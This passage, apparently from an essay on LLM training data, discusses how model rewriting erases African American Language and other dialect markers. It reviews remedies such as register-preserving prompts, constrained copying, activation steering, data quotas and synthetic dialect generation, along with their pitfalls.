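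Another option is to tell the rewriting model to keep the register. Navneet and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for better clarity and grammar while preserving "cultural voice" and regional expressions. They report that it reduced erasure by 29% relative to the prompt for professional language. But a neutral prompt that asked only for clarity and grammar already reduced erasure by 19%. Compared with the neutral prompt, the extra instruction reduced erasure by just 12%, from 9.3% to 8.2%.

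Some of the surviving markers also lost their social meaning. With Mistral-7B, such cases rose from 8% to 23%. For instance, "kindly" might remain in a sentence, but as ordinary politeness and not as a sign of respect for someone senior. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) similarly say in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that efforts to make models' output more varied may change it only superficially.

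Stricter controls worked better. Navneet and colleagues tagged the markers in 200 texts and constrained the model to copy them, which cut erasure by 47% with almost no loss of meaning. This method needs a list of forms to protect, and a list can't cover a whole dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* avoids the list by shifting a model's internal activity in the direction that separates AAL from standard English. Without retraining, this increased the six models' tendency to continue AAL text in AAL about twice as much as the best alternative did. No one has tried it on rewriting web pages, and the rewrites would still have to pass the final selection.

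Developers can also set aside part of the training data for original text in each register. For example, a developer could use a classifier like the one Myntti and colleagues used to find forum discussions, and reserve, say, 10% of the tokens for the best ones. This wouldn't necessarily hurt benchmark scores, since more conversational text helped slightly in *BeyondWeb* (2025).

A quota for forums doesn't guarantee that the training data will include any AAL. If 4 in 1,000 forum pages were in AAL, a 10% forum quota would make AAL 0.04% of the data, or less if AAL pages ranked near the bottom of the forum pages. A quota for AAL itself would need a more reliable dialect classifier, so the deliberately chosen sources that Deas and colleagues recommend look more promising.

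### Synthetic dialect

If real AAL is scarce, a developer could have a model turn standard English into AAL. This is cheap and can produce any amount of text, but the results can contain errors that a developer who doesn't speak AAL won't notice.

*Say It Another Way* (2025) includes a prompt for such conversions. The prompt describes AAL as systematic and rule-governed, and instructs the model to avoid stereotypes and preserve the meaning. Yet its example of habitual *be* turns "I am at the office", which usually means the speaker is there now, into "I be at the office", which means the speaker is regularly there. If a model followed this example over millions of pages, the next model trained on those pages would learn that habitual *be* is just another way to say *am*. A careless rewrite of the truck post would introduce the same confusion in the opposite direction.

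Rewriting also risks exaggerating a dialect. *DialectLLM* (2026) warns that existing dialect data is often exaggerated and that generators can reinforce stereotypes if they treat every documented feature as fit for use. Real speakers use some features in some situations, but a generator told to write AAL may put one in every clause. Prompts of this kind produced the heavy AAL that the students in Finch and colleagues' study disliked.

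Synthetic dialect also seems to be easier for models than dialect written by people. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning problems lowered models' scores much less when AAL features were inserted by rule than when people wrote the AAL versions. A developer who both trained and tested on synthetic AAL could therefore conclude that a model understood the dialect when it had learned only the generator's rules. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) describes a similar problem in work on Korean dialects, where a measure tied to how the synthetic data was built can inflate apparent recovery. A fair test would use text from real speakers that was not used to make the training data.
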